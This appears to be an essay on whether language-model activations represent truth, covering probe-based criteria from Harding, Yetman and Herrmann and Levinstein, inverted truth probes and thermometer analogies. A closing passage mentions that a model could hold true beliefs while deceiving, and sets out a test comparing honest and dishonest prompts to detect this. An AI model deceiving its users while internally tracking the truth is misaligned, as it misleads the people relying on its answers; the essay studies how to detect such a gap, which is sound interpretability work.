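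The standard that the unit should respond only to horses comes from the person looking at the network. Steve explains that philosophers wanted a standard that belongs to the system itself. He finds such a standard especially hard to apply to language models. A model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the text well, and so doing what training rewarded.

The two speakers discuss an answer based on function. A heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping blood explains why hearts evolved. A heart that stops still has that function. Similarly, training might have optimised a unit to respond to horses, even if it sometimes responds to cows. Researchers would then have to study the pressures during training as well as the correlations in the finished network. John presents this as one way to handle misrepresentation, not necessarily the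 right one.

One commenter rejects the appeal to purpose and holds that a response to a cow at night is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and then sees a cow, has made a mistake, but someone who thought brown fur and black-and-white patches equally likely has not. The commenter also wants perceptions to be right or wrong even when they don't affect survival, as when someone tells a star from a comet.

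Another commenter notes that if nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, evolution may never have selected against mistaking one for a horse. Past selection would then give no reason to call the response a malfunction. A third commenter questions whether training puts pressure on single units at all, since a network with enough units for odd combinations, such as "horse or night cow or submarine", could still recognise everything correctly.

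The prediction standard avoids these two problems, and it depends on what a state leads the rest of the network to predict. If the "horse" unit led the network to predict a cow, its response to a horse would produce bad predictions, however much information it carried. The standard works less well for truth in language models. In a text full of falsehoods, the best prediction of the next sentence may be another falsehood, so good predictions don't guarantee that the model has the facts right.

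### Three criteria and their tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns the philosophical requirements for representation into experiments with probes. For Harding, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and a particular activation vector could misrepresent the property.

For the information criterion, she requires a probe whose average cross-entropy on test data is below some threshold. This guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information between the activations and the property.

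Nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so to test the use criterion Harding substitutes successful probes for them, preferably linear ones that are no larger than necessary. A suitable edit makes the output of every such probe less certain about the property and leaves the output of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, the network was using the information. For example, a model might complete "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an edit to grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was using number. If the edit changes the output to 99% "was" and 1% "were", it has disturbed something other than number.

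Harding has to choose a probe to say how much information a single activation vector carries. Mutual information is defined for variables, and a single vector is a constant, so its mutual information with anything is zero. A vector is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. If one truth probe gives a vector a score of 2, the probe with opposite weights gives it a score of −2, and nothing in the vector itself makes one reading better than the other.

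Her measure for a single vector is the negative entropy of the probe's answer. For a truth probe that assigns probability p to "true", this is

−H(p) = p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The value is 0 if the probe is certain and −1 bit if it assigns 0.5 to each answer. It is −0.47 bits at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. The formula does not include whether the statement is true, so the measure depends on how certain the probe is and not on whether it is correct.

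This suits Harding's purpose, because a vector that misrepresents a statement has to point firmly to the wrong answer. It would be a poor score for a whole probe, since an inverted probe can assign its answers probabilities as high as an accurate probe does. Harding excludes inverted probes earlier by requiring a low cross-entropy.

Her test for misrepresentation edits a vector so that the predictions of all successful probes move closer to the correct label. If the model's output improves in the expected way, the original vector misrepresented the property. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb, and edits the vector until the probes' predictions shift towards "noun". The explanation holds for that vector only if BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

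The same test can show whether the network or the probe is mistaken. Suppose a truth probe with a low overall loss labels a true statement false, and we edit the vector until the probe labels the statement true. If the network had answered wrongly and now answers correctly, the vector misrepresented the statement. If the network had answered correctly and now does worse, the later layers were not using the vector as the probe did.

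No experiment can fully meet Harding's conditions, because there are too many possible probes and too many other properties to keep constant. She suggests training several probes and controlling for as many plausible properties as possible. She also points out that a researcher who tries to correct a vector by copying in activations from another run has to assume that the copied vector represents its own input correctly, which is part of what the experiment should establish.

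### A map with the compass reversed

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes conditions for representation that don't mention misrepresentation. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system can exploit that information, if doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman considers these conditions jointly sufficient but doesn't claim they are necessary.

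Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, partly because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures. Yetman objects that the same representation can lead to success or failure depending on how the system uses it. Someone who lines up a map of Toronto with a reversed compass will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. A map that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who stays on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, yet few people would deny that it represents something.

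These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. They do not show that something can represent without being able to misrepresent, because a map that is wrong about everything but the highways does misrepresent. Harding's criterion requires only that a vector could be wrong. Knowledge is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, since a belief that counts as knowledge could have been false if the world had been different.

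Yetman's own conditions depend little on direction. A network that reliably answered "FALSE" to true statements because of a truth-related activation could satisfy all four, since robust failure counts as robust behaviour. This is reasonable if the only question is whether the network has a representation of truth. As with the map, the representation may be sound even though a later step reverses it.

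Yetman also defends probes that fall below chance on negated statements, arguing that even if such a probe has found only a correlate of truth, the activations still carry information about truth indirectly. But that depends on the mix of statements, since the output of a probe that reads only the polarity-sensitive direction carries no information about truth when affirmative and negated statements are balanced.

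### What an inverted truth probe fails

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded answers to be mostly right on questions whose answers the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter has to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because on a set of well-established facts "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online".

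Coherence requires the answers to fit together. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and rephrasing a statement shouldn't change its probability. The method should also work on statements joined by words such as "and". We can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1.

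Uniformity requires the same decoding to work across subjects. If a model stored truth along a single direction but reversed it for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two decoding schemes. The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the state.

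Now take a coherent and accurate probe and reverse its answers, either on every subject or only on statements about plants:

| Criterion | Reversed on every subject | Reversed on plants only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fails | Fails on plants |
| Coherence between a statement and its negation | Passes | Passes |
| Coherence of "and" and "or" | Fails | Fails on plants |
| Uniformity | Passes | Fails |
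| Use, if tested by erasure | Can pass | Can pass |

The failure on "and" is useful because detecting it requires no factual labels. Suppose the original probe assigns 0.9 to one statement, 0.8 to another and 0.75 to the two joined by "and". Reversing the probe changes these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The joined statement now has a higher probability than either of its parts, which violates the rules of probability. Contrast-consistent search cannot detect this because it never compares a compound statement with its parts.

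The check requires knowing what "and" means. Reversing all the truth values turns the rule for "and" into the rule for "or", so someone who confused the two words would find the reversed probe coherent. The check also requires a probe that works on compound statements. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a finding by Marks and Tegmark that probes work better in later layers as statements become logically more complex, so a failure at an early layer might be unrelated to the sign.

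They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents truth can always assign the wrong truth value to a statement. But their accuracy criterion applies to the activations and the decoder together. A probe reversed on every subject fails it, while the probe with weights −w passes it on the same activations, so the failure counts against the probe rather than the network.

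### A thermometer with its scale upside down

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. If a thermometer's scale were printed upside down, with 40°C at the bottom and 0°C at the top, it would read 30°C in a 10°C room and 5°C in a 35°C room. The reading would still determine the temperature exactly, so the mutual information between the two would be as high as for a correct thermometer.

The error is in the thermometer's label, and it is an error only because people use the numbers on a thermometer to mean degrees of warmth. The liquid expands as it should. Someone who trusts the scale and puts on a coat at 35°C, because the thermometer reads 5, has read it correctly but has a false belief about the temperature. If the manufacturer had called the scale "degrees below 40", every reading would be right. A reader who knows about the misprint can subtract each reading from 40 to get the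 correct temperature.

In this comparison, the liquid stands for the activations, the scale for the probe and the reader for the researcher. A probe whose answers someone has reversed after training is like the misprinted scale. But a probe can also be inverted on new data without anyone reversing its answers. Water contracts as it warms from 0°C to 4°C and expands above that. If someone marks the scale of a water thermometer using only temperatures above 4°C, it will work well there, but at 1°C it will read about 7°C (ignoring the expansion of the glass), and the reading will rise as the water cools further. The scale is wrong because its maker extended it to temperatures at which he had never checked it, where the relation between the liquid and the temperature is reversed.

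Connecting the thermometer to a heater adds a part of the system that uses the thermometer's state. Suppose the heater switches on whenever the liquid falls below a certain level. Reprinting the scale doesn't affect the room, because the heater responds to the liquid, but reversing the wiring makes the heater switch on when the room is already hot. If the device's function is to keep the room at 20°C, this is an error in the device, and it doesn't depend on how anyone labels or reads the scale.

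### When the sign is a fact about the network

For a probe, the later layers take the place of the heater. Write u for the direction in the activations that most increases the network's tendency to answer "TRUE". A small push of size α along the probe's weights then changes that tendency by about

α (w · u)

If w · u is positive, the end that the probe labels "true" is also the end that makes the network answer "TRUE". If we multiply all the activations by −1 and adjust the next layer to keep the network's outputs the same, w and u both change sign, so w · u stays the same. The signs of the individual weights are therefore a convention, but whether the probe's "true" end matches the network's is not. Swapping the names "true" and "false" would change the sign of w · u, so the names have to keep their ordinary meanings.

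If the sign given to a direction matches how later layers use it, the sign is a fact about the network's behaviour, but the network can still misclassify a statement. As with the monkeys' calls, an error can arise if earlier layers place a true statement at the end of the direction that later layers treat as false. Training tends to remove such errors where they raise the loss, but they can appear on unfamiliar inputs.

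Language models are trained to predict text, so one might doubt that truth has any role in how they work. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal of a system doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in many areas because it helps. They also note that a model would need true beliefs to deceive well, which makes the answers to a single prompt poor evidence of what a direction means. Comparing honest and dishonest prompts is more informative:

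| Prompt | Effect of pushing towards "true" if the direction encodes truth | Effect if it encodes the planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | More "TRUE" | More "TRUE" |
| Answer falsely | More "FALSE" | More "TRUE" |

This comparison assumes that the network follows both instructions and that the edit is made before the network has computed its answer. If the effect reverses with the instruction, later layers are combining the direction with the instruction, as they would have to if the direction encoded truth.
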